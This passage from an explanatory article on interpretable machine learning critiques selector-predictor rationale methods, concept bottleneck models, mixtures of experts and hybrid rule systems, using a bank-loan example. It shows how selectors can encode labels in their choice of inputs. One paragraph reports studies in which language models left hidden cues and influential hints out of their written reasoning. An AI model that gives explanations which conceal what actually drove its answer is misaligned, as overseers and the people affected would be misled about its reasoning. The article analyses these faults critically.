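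L2X also needs the same k for every case. *INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number vary, so it might select two inputs for a straightforward applicant and nine for a difficult one. A third network, which sees all the inputs, serves as a baseline that makes the sampled training steps less erratic. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) tested INVASE on artificial data for which they knew which inputs were relevant. On one dataset, about 99% of the inputs it selected were relevant, but it found only 81% of the relevant ones.

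Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, avoided joint training. Their method, FRESH, trains an ordinary classifier on the full text, scores the words by any measure of importance, such as attention weights, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. It then trains a new classifier on those words alone. The scores don't have to describe the first classifier correctly, because the new classifier never receives the rest of the text.

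The table gives F1 scores, a measure of accuracy that here counts every class equally, for the best version of each method.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Lei and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading questions | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Clinical trial results | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
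| Single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

FRESH loses little performance on long texts and more on single sentences, where a fifth of the text is three or four words. Its scores also vary less across random seeds than those of the older method, which ranged from 0.47 to 0.84 on those sentences.

Jain and colleagues also asked people to label 100 film reviews from the selected passages. They were right 92% of the time with FRESH's passages and 84% of the time with random passages of the same length. People can tell from almost any third of a film review whether the critic liked the film, so good accuracy on a selection is weak evidence that the selector found the words that matter.

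### How the choice of input can carry the answer

Take pictures with only two pixels, each black or white, with all four combinations equally common. The label is "same" if the pixels match and "different" if they don't. The selector sees both pixels and may show the predictor one. Training could produce this arrangement:

| Left | Right | Label | Predictor sees | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
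| black | black | same | left: black | same |
| white | white | same | left: white | same |
| black | white | different | right: white | different |
| white | black | different | right: black | different |

The predictor outputs "same" whenever it receives the left pixel and "different" whenever it receives the right one, and it is always correct. The pixel's colour is useless for the prediction, since half the pictures with a black left pixel are "same" and half are "different". The selector has already classified the picture and encoded the label in its choice of which pixel to show. Anyone who read the explanation "the prediction is based on the left pixel, which is black" would learn nothing about why the picture got its label.

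This is leakage through the mask, which Jethani and colleagues call *encoding*. (Models that reason through named concepts can leak in a similar way.) The penalty on selected inputs makes encoding worse. Always showing both pixels incurs a penalty of 2λ, while the code in the table incurs λ. Showing nothing for "same" and one pixel for "different" reduces the average penalty to λ/2. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that if the inputs fully determine the label and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under joint training never selects more than one input.

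The effect also occurs with real images. L2X was trained on handwritten digits and allowed to select only one of the 784 pixels in each image. The pair of networks classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, although the brightness of a single pixel cannot show which of ten digits someone wrote.

The bank's selector could easily use such a code, because there are 34,220 ways to choose three inputs out of 60, and signalling approval or refusal takes only two of them. A selector therefore guarantees less than it seems to. Suppose it reads the postcode, withholds it, and then shows "years in current job" for applicants from some districts and "number of dependants" for the others. The ensemble can then act on the postcode without ever receiving it, and the officer would mislead the applicant even by accurately stating which inputs the ensemble saw.

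### The missing input that steers the choice

A selector can also hide an important input even if its selection doesn't encode the label. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. If troponin is abnormal in a patient with chest pain, heart imaging is the best guide to the risk of death, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the appropriate scan. The predictor can then infer from the type of scan whether troponin was abnormal, so the explanation omits the one measurement that mattered for every patient.

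They call such inputs *control flow features*, and they prove that joint training with a penalty favors solutions that omit them. In one of their artificial datasets, the sign of an eleventh input determined whether the label depended on the first two inputs or on the next four. L2X selected the eleventh input in 24% of cases and INVASE selected it in 41%, though it was relevant in every case.

### Training the predictor on random selections

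The code in the two-pixel example works only because the predictor learned what the selector's choices mean. Jethani and colleagues' REAL-X method prevents this by training the predictor on random masks, which keep each input with probability one half. These masks carry no information about the case, so the predictor has to learn to predict from the visible values alone. The selector then learns to choose inputs for this predictor, which does not adapt to its choices.

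With random masks, the two-pixel predictor learns that a black left pixel means "same" half the time. The selector's score for a picture is the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label, less λ for each pixel shown:

- both pixels: 0 − 2λ
- one pixel: −0.69 − λ
- no pixels: −0.69

If λ is below about 0.35, the selector does best by showing both pixels, and otherwise by showing none. Showing only one is never best, and the code no longer gives the selector an advantage.

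The same idea can be used to test other methods. EVAL-X gives the inputs chosen by any selector to a separate predictor trained on random masks. If accuracy collapses, the selector was probably using a code. The table shows the results for handwritten digits. BASE-X is a control that uses REAL-X's training procedure but lets the predictor adapt to the selector.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
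|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |

L2X's 11.4% accuracy is close to guessing among ten digits. The most useful comparison is between REAL-X and BASE-X, because the gap between them points to joint training as the cause and not some other detail of the software. BASE-X signalled some digits, such as 1 and 7, by selecting very few pixels or none. INVASE selected much the same pixels whatever the digit, so its poor result seems to have another cause as well.

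The exact figures should be read with caution. Jethani and colleagues chose settings that selected as few pixels as possible while keeping accuracy within five points of a network given the whole image. This reduced L2X to a single pixel, the case where encoding the prediction in the choice of pixel helps most. The test predictor was also trained on random masks that left about 392 of the 784 pixels visible, so it had practically never seen an image with only one. REAL-X also lost seven points when a different predictor was used to evaluate its selections, perhaps because its selector had learned the quirks of the predictor it was trained with.

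On chest X-rays, the task was to recognise an enlarged heart, which about half the images showed. Under EVAL-X, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 54.0% for L2X and from 74.3% to 51.7% for BASE-X, so predictions from either method's selected regions were little better than guessing. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last with 3.57. This shows that REAL-X's regions would be useful to a doctor, though the network may use them differently.

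REAL-X also selected the steering input in every case in the artificial data. But on the dataset described above, 10.7% of the inputs it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE.

### Codes that pass the test

A selector can mislead even when every word it shows is a good clue. Suppose two film reviews both contain "great" and "dull", but one is negative and the other positive. The selector processes each full review, infers the verdict, and shows only "dull" for the negative review and only "great" for the positive one. A predictor trained on random masks gets both right, because "dull" usually appears in negative reviews and "great" in positive ones. But both reviews contain both words, so neither word explains why the verdicts differ, and the selector doesn't show the text it used to infer them.

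Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations That Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding*, define encoding in a way that covers such cases. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing which inputs the selector picked helps predict the label even when their values are already known. A non-encoding explanation contains all the informative inputs that went into producing it. They prove that EVAL-X does not reliably rank non-encoding explanations above encoding ones. Neither do scores that retrain a predictor on the selected inputs, such as FRESH. They propose a new score, STRIPE-X, that reliably ranks non-encoding explanations higher.

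Separate training therefore only partly protects FRESH. Its selector isn't rewarded for encoding the label in its selections, because the final classifier does not exist yet. But the importance scores come from a network that processes the full text, and the final classifier trains only on the resulting selections. If the selections happen to differ between good and bad reviews in some way beyond their words, the classifier can learn that difference.

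### Seeing, choosing and using

Even a selection without any code shows only what the predictor saw. Jain and colleagues can guarantee which part of a document the classifier used, but they write that their approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected" and that they do not clearly understand how the classifier uses it.

A refused applicant therefore can't tell whether one fewer missed payment would have been enough for approval, and the officer can't explain why the selector left out the applicant's long time in the same job, which might have helped.

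In an example from *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), a language network classified a medical report as describing no abnormality, and LIME identified "no" as the word that contributed most. According to the report, there is no fluid around the lungs, no collapsed lung and no sign of pneumonia. A doctor who learns that the network relied on "no" still doesn't know which of these findings it took into account, or whether it connected the word to any of them.

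A post-hoc method could estimate how the predictor used the selected inputs, with the usual doubts about fidelity.

### Selectors in the age of large language models

Researchers still build these systems, now with pretrained networks. Dai and Goebel use one such network as the selector and another as the predictor, and aim to keep about 10% of the word pieces in a film review or 15% of the patches in a photograph. Small networks do badly at this, so they first train a large pair, then train the small pair to match its selections and predictions. One small network misclassified a review because of a complaint about a television version of the film, but classified it correctly after learning from the larger pair's selections. Dai and Goebel report that this training significantly improves the small networks' accuracy on all three of their datasets.

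They also write that blanking the other inputs guarantees that the prediction uses only the selected ones. This is true of the inputs' values, but the software adds information about position after the blanking, so the predictor can tell where in the photograph the visible patches were. Because the selector and predictor still learn together, they could use those positions as a code, and a small pair that imitated a large one would copy its code too. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) likewise describes the design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification, but in the two-pixel example the selected colour had no effect on the prediction.

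Large language models usually explain their answers in sentences instead. These explanations don't even guarantee that they mention everything the answer was based on, because the model has read the whole input. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises several studies that found such omissions. In one, models often relied on hidden cues and omitted them from their written reasoning. In another, newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Putting a selector in front of the model would at least limit what it can read.

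The problem remains when the selector is a language model. Puli and colleagues prompted one to explain the sentiment of film reviews without encoding the answer, but their score showed that its explanations still encoded it.

### A selector that people can read

The simplest readable selector is a fixed list of inputs. If the ensemble receives income, debts and missed payments for every applicant, the mask never changes, so it carries no information about any particular applicant. The postcode can then affect the prediction only through its correlation with those three inputs. The officer also knows why those inputs were chosen, because the reason is the same for everyone and the bank can write it down.

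A fixed list even helps explain how the ensemble uses its inputs. If the bank sorts each of the three inputs into ten bands, there are only 1,000 possible combinations, so the ensemble's answers would fit in a table. Officers could look up how one fewer missed payment would have changed the prediction. A selector that can choose any three of 60 inputs would require 34,220 such tables.

The price is that some applicants need inputs that aren't on the list. A short rule can allow for that:

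```
if self-employed  -> debts, missed payments, business revenue
else              -> debts, missed payments, income, years in job
```

The only information this mask gives the ensemble is whether someone is self-employed, as anyone can confirm by reading the rule. The bank therefore only has to add employment status to the list of things that influenced the decision. A neural selector may pass on just as little information, but nobody can confirm that by reading the selector.

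Fixed lists don't work directly for text, because the word in a given position, such as the fifth, changes from review to review. The nearest equivalent is a fixed vocabulary. For example, a selector could keep every word that appears in a published list of 500 terms of praise and blame. It would then have to pass on both "great" and "dull" whenever a review contained them, and couldn't drop one to favor a particular prediction. But it would miss any opinion the critic expressed in other words, which is why researchers turned to trained selectors.

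## Does the approach work for images and language?

A rule can decide a case only if each of its conditions means the same thing in every case. "Three or more missed payments" meets this requirement, but a pixel or a single word usually doesn't.

### Why the readable model needs concepts first

Suppose the bank lends against houses and uses a photograph of each house to help predict default. A program could produce a rule like this:

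```
if pixel (112, 40) is darker than 90 and pixel (310, 77) is lighter than 200  -> refuse
```

Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models* that rule-based and additive models are mainly used for tabular data. Anyone can check whether a rule about pixels applies to a photo of a house, but nobody can say what the rule has to do with the house. Words carry more meaning than pixels, but the same word can count for or against a film, as "dull" does in "never a dull moment" and "a dull evening". For images, researchers first translate the picture into *concepts*, which are features that people have names for, such as "damaged roof".

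A *concept bottleneck model* makes its prediction in two steps:

f(x) = r(g(x))

Here g is a neural network that scores each concept on a list, and r is a simple model, often a weighted sum, that receives only those scores. In an example from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), g scores signs such as bone spurs and r uses the scores to estimate how severe a patient's arthritis is.

The opaque network processes every case first and the readable model comes last, which is the reverse of the order in a hybrid model. A loan officer could see how many points "damaged roof" added to the risk, and could correct that score by hand if the roof was sound. But the officer could not see how the network calculated the score.

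The explanation leaves out how the concept scores are computed from the input, and this gap matters. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to trace learned concepts back to the input and found that they did not correspond to anything meaningful in it. This is not conclusive, because post-hoc methods can mislead. But the interpretable model cannot be used to check the finding, because it receives only the scores.

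The evidence on accuracy is mixed. *Concept Bottleneck Models* reports errors comparable to those of standard networks. In tests by Ghosh and colleagues on photographs of birds, however, a concept bottleneck model was right 65% of the time and the black box 88%. With a newer type of network, a vision transformer, the figures were 86% and 92%. On animal photographs with richer concept labels, the gap was one percentage point with the older network and five with the newer one. A likely reason for such losses, given in the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is that the bottleneck can discard useful information that no listed concept covers.

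Early versions also needed people to label the concepts in every training image. According to *CHOQOLATE* (2026), models trained on matching images and text, such as CLIP, have removed that need. The bank could type "damaged roof" and let CLIP score every photograph for it. This saves labour, but the scores then come from another network that nobody can follow. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) drops the list of concepts. One model writes a caption for the image, and a separate text classifier decides from the caption alone. An officer could compare the caption with the photograph, which is easier than judging a score of 0.83.

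### When a concept score carries more than its name

A concept score can contain information beyond the concept it is named for, which is called *concept leakage*. Similarly, a selector's choice of inputs can encode the answer.

Suppose every house in a set of photographs has a damaged roof. Half the houses are in district A, where the owners later default, and half are in district B, where they repay. The network gives "damaged roof" a score of 0.99 in district A and 0.90 in district B. Both scores are confident and correct. If the final step uses a threshold of 0.95, it predicts every default. The stated reason is a damaged roof, but the owners who repaid also had damaged roofs, and the explanation doesn't include the district.

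Training can reward this. If both parts train jointly, they minimise

prediction loss + λ × concept loss

With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.99 for every house gives a concept loss of 0.010. The two-score code raises the average to 0.058, but it can cut the prediction loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing between two equally likely outcomes, to almost zero. In joint training, the code therefore gives a lower total loss unless λ is above about 14. Even then, the network could keep using a code and reduce the concept loss by moving the two scores closer together.

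*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* describes two alternatives to joint training. In sequential training, the network learns the concepts first, and the final step then learns from the network's scores. Training doesn't reward the network for creating a code, but the final step can still use accidental differences between scores. In independent training, the final step learns from the true yes-or-no labels, so it never learns that 0.90 and 0.99 mean different things. *Caption Bottleneck Models* follows the same principle by keeping the classifier's training from influencing the captions.

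*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) changes the training requirement instead. An ordinary concept bottleneck model only has to predict each concept from an internal value, so the value can also contain other information. A "minimal" version also has to predict the value from the concept. Knowing that a roof is damaged doesn't help to predict whether the value is 0.90 or 0.99, so this requirement would penalise values that differ between the districts.

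### Route, Interpret, Repeat

A single readable model may be too simple for all the pictures, since different photographs of one bird species can show different features. Ghosh and colleagues divide the pictures among several readable models, which they call experts. Their method, Route, Interpret, Repeat, starts with a trained black box and a layer that computes concept scores from its internal values. Each round then has three steps:

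1. A gate uses the concept scores to send each picture either to a new expert or onward.
2. The expert learns to reproduce the black box's output on the pictures it receives, and gives its reasons as logical rules about concepts.
3. The last few layers of the black box retrain on what the expert failed to reproduce, with the emphasis on pictures that no expert has taken. The result is the black box for the next round.

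The gate and the expert train together to minimise the average loss on the expert's pictures, and the expert must take at least a set share of the pictures. Without that minimum, it could keep only a few very easy ones. The rounds stop when the experts cover at least 90% of the pictures or when the remaining network's accuracy falls below 70%. The tests ended with three to six experts. For one species, the bay-breasted warbler, one expert's rules included a solid belly pattern and another's included grey legs.

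The table shows five of the seven tests. The figures for birds and animals are accuracies, and those for the medical images are AUCs.

| Images | Share decided by experts | Experts on their share | Whole system | Black box alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (older network) | 90% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Birds (vision transformer) | 95% | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Animals (vision transformer) | 94% | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
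| Skin lesions | 90% | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Chest X-rays (fluid around the lungs) | 98% | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the method does not compromise the black box's performance, but they base this on the experts' own results, which leave out the hardest pictures. The whole system scored two to five points lower than the black box in all seven tests.

The experts' results also look better than they are. For the whole system to reach 0.84 in the first row, the remaining network must have classified about two thirds of its tenth of the pictures correctly. If the original black box did about as well on that tenth, it was right on about 90% of the other pictures, compared with 86% for the experts. Ghosh and colleagues did find that the original black box also performs badly on the pictures left at the end, so these pictures go to an opaque model only because the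 experts can't handle them.

A simpler design, which adds an opaque correction to the output of one concept-based model, did slightly better in six of the seven tests. It scored 0.85 on the birds in the first row. But as in other additive designs, the concepts don't fully explain the prediction for any picture.

In Route, Interpret, Repeat, the expert's rules fully explain the last step, but the earlier steps remain opaque. The gate is a neural network that sends a picture to an expert if its output is at least 0.5, so nobody can read why a picture went to one expert and not another. The concept scores come from the original black box's internal values. The researchers kept any concept they could predict with an accuracy or AUC of at least 0.7, so a rule may rely on a concept that is predicted wrongly in three pictures out of ten.

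The rules can still expose a serious fault in a network. Ghosh and colleagues trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and it learned to rely on the background. It correctly classified 96% of waterbirds photographed on water but only 67% of those on land. For one waterbird that the network mistook for a landbird, the expert's rule included the concept "forest", a clue to the cause that the wrong label alone did not give. The researchers then removed the background information from the network and trained new experts, which were 89% to 91% accurate in both settings.

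### The interpretable mixture of experts

Ismail, Arik and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable Mixture of Experts*, train a gate and a group of readable experts together instead of extracting the experts from a black box. The experts are linear models or small "soft" decision trees, which blend their branches so that they can be trained like a neural network. The gate gives each expert a probability, and only the most probable expert makes the prediction. In a hierarchical version, another gate first chooses between a trained neural network and the group of experts.

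Training has two stages. In the first, the gate and experts learn together. The objective rewards accurate predictions, keeps every expert in use and encourages the experts to differ. For data collected over time, the objective also discourages the gate from switching experts at every step. In the second stage, only the gate continues to learn. The hierarchical version adds a penalty for using the neural network, which serves the same purpose as the reward for transparency in a hybrid rule set.

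The main test predicted sales at Rossmann stores with 20 experts. Lower errors are better.

| System | Gate | Share decided by readable experts | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear model | None | 100% | 1,499 |
| Linear experts | Linear | 100% | 1,299 |
| Linear experts | Neural | 100% | 671 |
| Soft-tree experts | Neural | 100% | 548 |
| Linear experts and a neural network | Readable | 18% | 453 |
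| Soft-tree experts and a neural network | Neural | 43% | 452 |
| Neural network alone | None | 0% | 458 |

Readable experts could handle 43% of the cases without losing accuracy. The small advantage over the network alone is within the reported variation, so it is not evidence of a gain.

In the two rows with only linear experts, replacing the linear gate with a neural one cut the error by almost half, so much of the prediction had moved into the gate. In an extreme case, each of the 20 experts could return one fixed sales figure, and the gate would determine the prediction by choosing among them. The table would still count every case as readable, so the share of readable decisions means much less when nobody can read the gate.

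Ismail and colleagues tested whether people could use the explanations from a mixture with a readable gate. Fifteen participants predicted how a change in the input would affect the forecast. They were right 69% of the time with the experts' formulas and 42% of the time with SHAP explanations of a neural network. But the mixture in this study was fully readable, with no neural network as a fallback, and mixtures of that kind had errors about two to three times as large as the network's.

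All these tests used tables or time series, and Ismail and colleagues left images and text for future work. *A Heterogeneous Mixture of Experts Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) develops the idea by dividing the cases among different families of readable model within one statistical framework. The better evidence for images still comes from Route, Interpret, Repeat, whose developers also left text for future work.

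### Hybrid models on film and Yelp reviews

Wang and Lin tested their hybrid rule sets and linear models on text by predicting a film's financial success from professional critics' reviews and whether a Yelp review was helpful. They report that the trade-off between accuracy and transparency followed a very similar trend to the one for tabular data, and they give the details in an appendix.

In two of their four tables, however, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose, so the comparison does not show that a model can make readable decisions about text without losing accuracy. Both tasks also involve assigning one of two labels to a whole document. A model can often choose the right label from a few telling words, and it never has to write a sentence.

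### Language models with a concept layer

A loan model predicts one of two outcomes, but a language model generates text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary that may contain 100,000 of them. No short rule list can cover that many outcomes, so most work on readable language models has built concepts into the model instead.

Classifying text is the easier problem. *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which use GPT-4 to infer the concepts without human labels. The paper's own system recognises both hate speech and replies that counter it. Its concepts are adjectives, and a language model rates how well each one fits a text. A moderator can easily check whether "aggressive" fits a comment, but not how the language model arrived at its rating. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) places concepts at several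 layers of a network. The network learns these concepts itself, so people still have to work out what they mean.

Few of these ideas have been applied to models that generate text. *From Found to Designed* (2026) observes that research on large language models has only recently begun to treat concepts as a design principle. One alternative restricts a model's internal values to a fixed codebook, but *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* warns that results for this method come from relatively small models and few tasks.

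The most detailed recent example is Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how they labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, from broad themes such as sports to a formal tone. An opaque network processes the text first and produces a list of internal numbers, h, for each token. A concept layer then splits h into three parts:

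h = k + u + ε

The part k is a weighted sum of labelled concepts, u is a weighted sum of unlabelled concepts that the model learned by itself, and ε is the remainder. The last step is linear, so each token's score divides exactly into contributions from these three parts. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute to a token.

Madsen and colleagues define ε as h − k − u, so the parts add up to h whatever the concepts are, and the exact division therefore proves less than it seems to. As long as ε stays in place, the last step receives the same numbers as it would without a concept layer. The division becomes meaningful through training, which randomly drops values from ε so that the model has to learn to predict through the concepts. The developers also tried removing ε altogether, but they kept it because the model's abilities suffered too much without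 it.

They report that concepts account for 88% of the finished base model's predictions, and 89% after training to follow instructions. The formula is

(|K| + |U|) / (|K| + |U| + |E|)

where K, U and E are the contributions of k, u and ε to a token's score. The unlabelled concepts count in full. If K were 1, U were 7 and E were 1, the result would be 89%, although labelled concepts supplied only one ninth of the total. The published figure therefore does not show how much of a prediction a person could put into words.

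Leakage can occur here too. In an example from Madsen and colleagues, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. To discourage this, they often replaced the model's own concept scores with the true labels during training. They also penalised overlap between the labelled and unlabelled parts. Their overlap measure fell from 1.91 to 1.55 in the second stage of training, but rose to 2.86 after instruction training. The rise shows that the two parts became less separate, although the measure captures linear overlap rather than leakage itself.

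Changing a concept inside the model changes what it writes. Without any intervention, text scored an average of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 2 for the presence of a randomly chosen concept. Strengthening the concept inside the finished base model raised this to 1.25. Describing the concept in a prompt to an earlier version raised it only to 0.91, but produced more fluent text, with a quality score of 1.59 compared with 1.06. The labels therefore describe real effects on the text, but prompting is often a better way to get good text on a topic.

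The loss in accuracy is harder to determine. The table gives average benchmark scores for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. The other models' averages come from their published scores.

| Version | Benchmarks | Steerling-8B | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7 | 51.6 | 57.8 (six models) |
| After instruction training | 6 | 33.6 | 45.4 (five models) |

Madsen and colleagues describe the base model as within about 10% of the other models, which is roughly right. The shortfall is 26% for the instruction-trained version, which is the one people would talk to. However, the other models used two to 16 times as much computing power, so the table does not isolate the effect of the concept layer.

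Smaller experiments come closer to doing so. The developers trained networks with and without the concept layer at several sizes, and found a small, fixed difference in how performance improved with computing power. They concluded that the performance lost to interpretability does not grow with scale. But the concept layer made up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models and only about 4% in Steerling-8B, which they acknowledge distorts the fitted trends. All the figures come from the company that built the model, so independent tests would carry more weight.

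Steerling-8B still runs an opaque network for every token. A readable front model would instead answer simple requests before the language model sees them. The bank could try this on its website:

```
if the message contains "opening hours"  -> show the opening hours
else                                     -> language model
```

A customer could see exactly why they got this answer, but the rule would also send the opening hours to someone who wrote, "I came during opening hours and nobody would discuss my loan." A better rule would apply only if the customer is asking for the opening hours. As with the photograph of the house, recognising that takes another model, which is probably opaque.

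Wang and Lin's hybrids are the only text systems described above that put the readable model first. Their results are very weak evidence for using one in front of a language model, because they come from two labelling tasks from 2021, and neither tested whether a readable model can recognise the requests it could safely answer.

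## What remains unexplained when the black box still decides some cases?

A hybrid model leaves 400 of the bank's 1,000 applicants without a reason for the decision, and they may be the ones who most need it. Ferry and colleagues base the design on the idea that not every case is hard to classify, so the rules decide the easy ones, such as an applicant with four missed payments who could have guessed why the bank refused. The ensemble decides cases like an applicant with one missed payment, moderate debts and three years in the same job, who could not guess the reason for a refusal.

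Mistakes can also be concentrated among the cases passed to the black box. In the worked example of the training objective, which uses invented figures, the rules got 48 of their 600 applications wrong and the black box got 90 of its 400 wrong. About two thirds of the wrongly decided applicants (90 of 138) would therefore be given no reason that they could dispute. Ghosh and colleagues found something similar with photographs, where the original black box also did badly on the pictures that no readable expert could handle. The gap was smaller in one HybridCORELS model for American employment data, where the black box was only about two percentage points less accurate on its cases than the rules were on theirs.

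### What "no rule applied" tells an applicant

With the bank's rule list, the phrase means that the applicant missed fewer than three payments in the past year, and either owes at least 20% of income or has held the job for less than five years. But many different applicants fit that description, and the ensemble approves some and refuses others.

The list also gives a refused applicant one guaranteed route to approval. Suppose an applicant has one missed payment, seven years in the job and debts of 24% of income. The second rule would have approved the loan if the debts were below 20%, and an officer can say so without running the ensemble. A bank whose rules only refuse people could not offer this guarantee. But the rule does not explain why the ensemble refused the loan. The ensemble may have based the refusal on something else, and debts of 22% might have been low enough.

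### Reviewing or explaining the remainder

One reply to the objection is that people can review cases more carefully when there are fewer of them. If officers have 100 hours to review 1,000 applications, they can spend six minutes on each. If they review only the 400 that no rule covers, they can spend 15 minutes on each.

How much this helps depends on what the officer does. An officer who only confirms or overturns the ensemble's answer cannot explain how the ensemble reached it, and may invent a reason, as the nurses at Duke did with their sepsis alerts. An officer who decides each application from scratch can give real reasons, but the bank then loses any accuracy advantage the ensemble had on those applications, which was why it kept the ensemble.

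The bank could instead apply a post-hoc explainer to the 400 cases that the rules pass on. Only its fidelity on those cases then matters, and an overall figure can badly overstate it. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the ensemble on 900 of 1,000 applications. It might agree on 585 of the 600 that the rules decide (97.5%) but on only 315 of the other 400 (79%). About one in five of the applicants who need an explanation would then get one for the wrong outcome.

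The explainer should also query the whole hybrid. Suppose an officer wants to know whether lower debts would have helped the applicant who owes 24% of income, and runs the ensemble alone on a copy of the application with debts of 19%. The ensemble might still refuse, but the hybrid would approve, because the second rule would decide the case before it reached the ensemble. An officer who relied on the ensemble's refusal would wrongly tell the applicant that lower debts would not have helped.

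Wang and Lin warn that different explainers, or one explainer with different settings, can explain the same prediction differently. A hybrid that sends 400 of 1,000 people to the black box limits this problem to those 400 but doesn't solve it for them. A dishonest builder could also still make LIME or SHAP give misleading explanations of those 400 decisions.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose another lender has 750 applicants in group A and 250 in group B. Its rules decide 80% of the cases in A and 40% in B. On the cases they decide, the rules are one percentage point more accurate than the black box for A and six points less accurate for B.

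| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |
| Decided by rules | 600 (80%) | 100 (40%) | 700 (70%) |
| Left to the black box | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Change in errors, compared with the black box alone | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| Change in the group's accuracy | +0.8 points | −2.4 points | 0 |

The lender could truthfully say that it had made 70% of its decisions readable without losing any accuracy overall. But group B, which makes up a quarter of the applicants, receives half of the unexplained decisions and is the only group for which accuracy falls.

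Ordinary training can produce this result without anyone intending it. With a reward for transparency of 0.05, as in the earlier example, the algorithm would reject a separate rule for these 100 members of B, because its six extra errors would add 0.006 to the objective and its coverage would subtract only 0.005. But if the same rules also cover the 600 members of A, the errors cancel out in the total and the algorithm keeps the rules.

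The lender cannot fix this by changing coverage alone. If it raised B's coverage to 80% and the rules did as badly on the additional 100 people, those people would get reasons, but B would also have six more errors. If it stopped applying the rules to B, accuracy would recover, but none of B's 250 members would get a reason. Rules built for B might do better. Self-employed applicants, for example, may need a condition about business revenue that would be useless for salaried applicants.

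*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, argues that European and American rules create a strong demand for auditable fairness in explanations. A hybrid model makes one part of such an audit simple, since anyone with the hybrid's rules and the applications can count how many people in each group get a reason.

### Identical predictions, different reasons

Ferry and colleagues draw four hybrid models that give the same prediction for every possible input but divide the inputs differently between their two components. The same can happen at the bank. If the ensemble already refuses everyone with three or more missed payments, the bank can delete its first rule without changing any decisions. Transparency then falls from 0.60 to 0.35, and 250 people who used to get a complete reason now get none.

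An accuracy test doesn't distinguish these two systems, and sometimes the transparency figure doesn't either. If the rules and the black box agreed on every case, the second lender's rules could cover 80% of group A and 40% of group B, or 70% of each. Both versions would have a transparency of 0.7 and make the same decisions. Ferry and colleagues suggest choosing among equivalent hybrids by their theoretical bound, but that calculation doesn't account for who the applicants are. Somebody has to decide who should get reasons. Otherwise the search algorithm determines who gets them, and the result may change with a new training run.

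### Readable rules that are wrong or unfair

In the worked example, 48 people received a complete and faithful reason for a mistaken decision. The reason is most useful to them when the mistake came from incorrect data. For example, an applicant refused for four missed payments can produce bank statements showing that they missed only two.

An applicant can see a fault in a rule but can't do much about it. A rule that refuses people with substantial debts and less than a year in their job will refuse an indebted applicant who has just moved to a better job. The employment rules that predicted no job for wives and a job for husbands were also readable. Only the bank can change its rules, and readability helps only if someone there reads them looking for faults.

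### Coverage after deployment

Because transparency depends on who applies, a count made before launch may not hold afterwards. If group B grew from a quarter to half of the second lender's applicants, the unchanged rules would decide 400 of 500 people in A and 200 of 500 in B, so transparency would fall from 70% to 60%. The rules would make four fewer errors than the black box in A and 12 more in B, so the system, which had not reduced accuracy before, would now reduce it by 0.8 percentage points.

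Transparency can also stay the same when the rules' decisions change. Before a recession, the bank's rules refuse 250 applicants and approve 350. If they refuse 350 and approve 250 during the recession, transparency is still 0.6, because the rules still decide 600 cases.

### Tests to run before launch

The first comparison should be with a model that explains every case. In *Comparing explanations from glass-box and black-box machine-learning models*, Kuk, Bobek and Nalepa (2022) tested whether a readable model could compete with explained black boxes on six small tabular datasets. They trained seven types of black box and used three post-hoc methods to generate an if-then rule for each prediction. They then used those rules as a classifier and compared the best results with those of an ordinary decision tree.

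The tree did better on three datasets (banknotes, irises and types of glass). On cancer and wine, the best explained black box did slightly but not significantly better. The tree did considerably worse on the *Titanic* passenger records. Kuk and colleagues conclude that research on inherently explainable models is worth the investment, especially for tabular data. They used default settings throughout, and bugs gave one explainer some scores of zero. Their results are therefore a reason to try a tree first, but they don't show how well it would do at a bank.

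Before launching a hybrid, the bank could run these tests:

1. Tune the best interpretable model that officers would accept, with as much care as the ensemble, and compare it with the hybrid on applications that neither has used. If it does as well, the bank does not need the black box.
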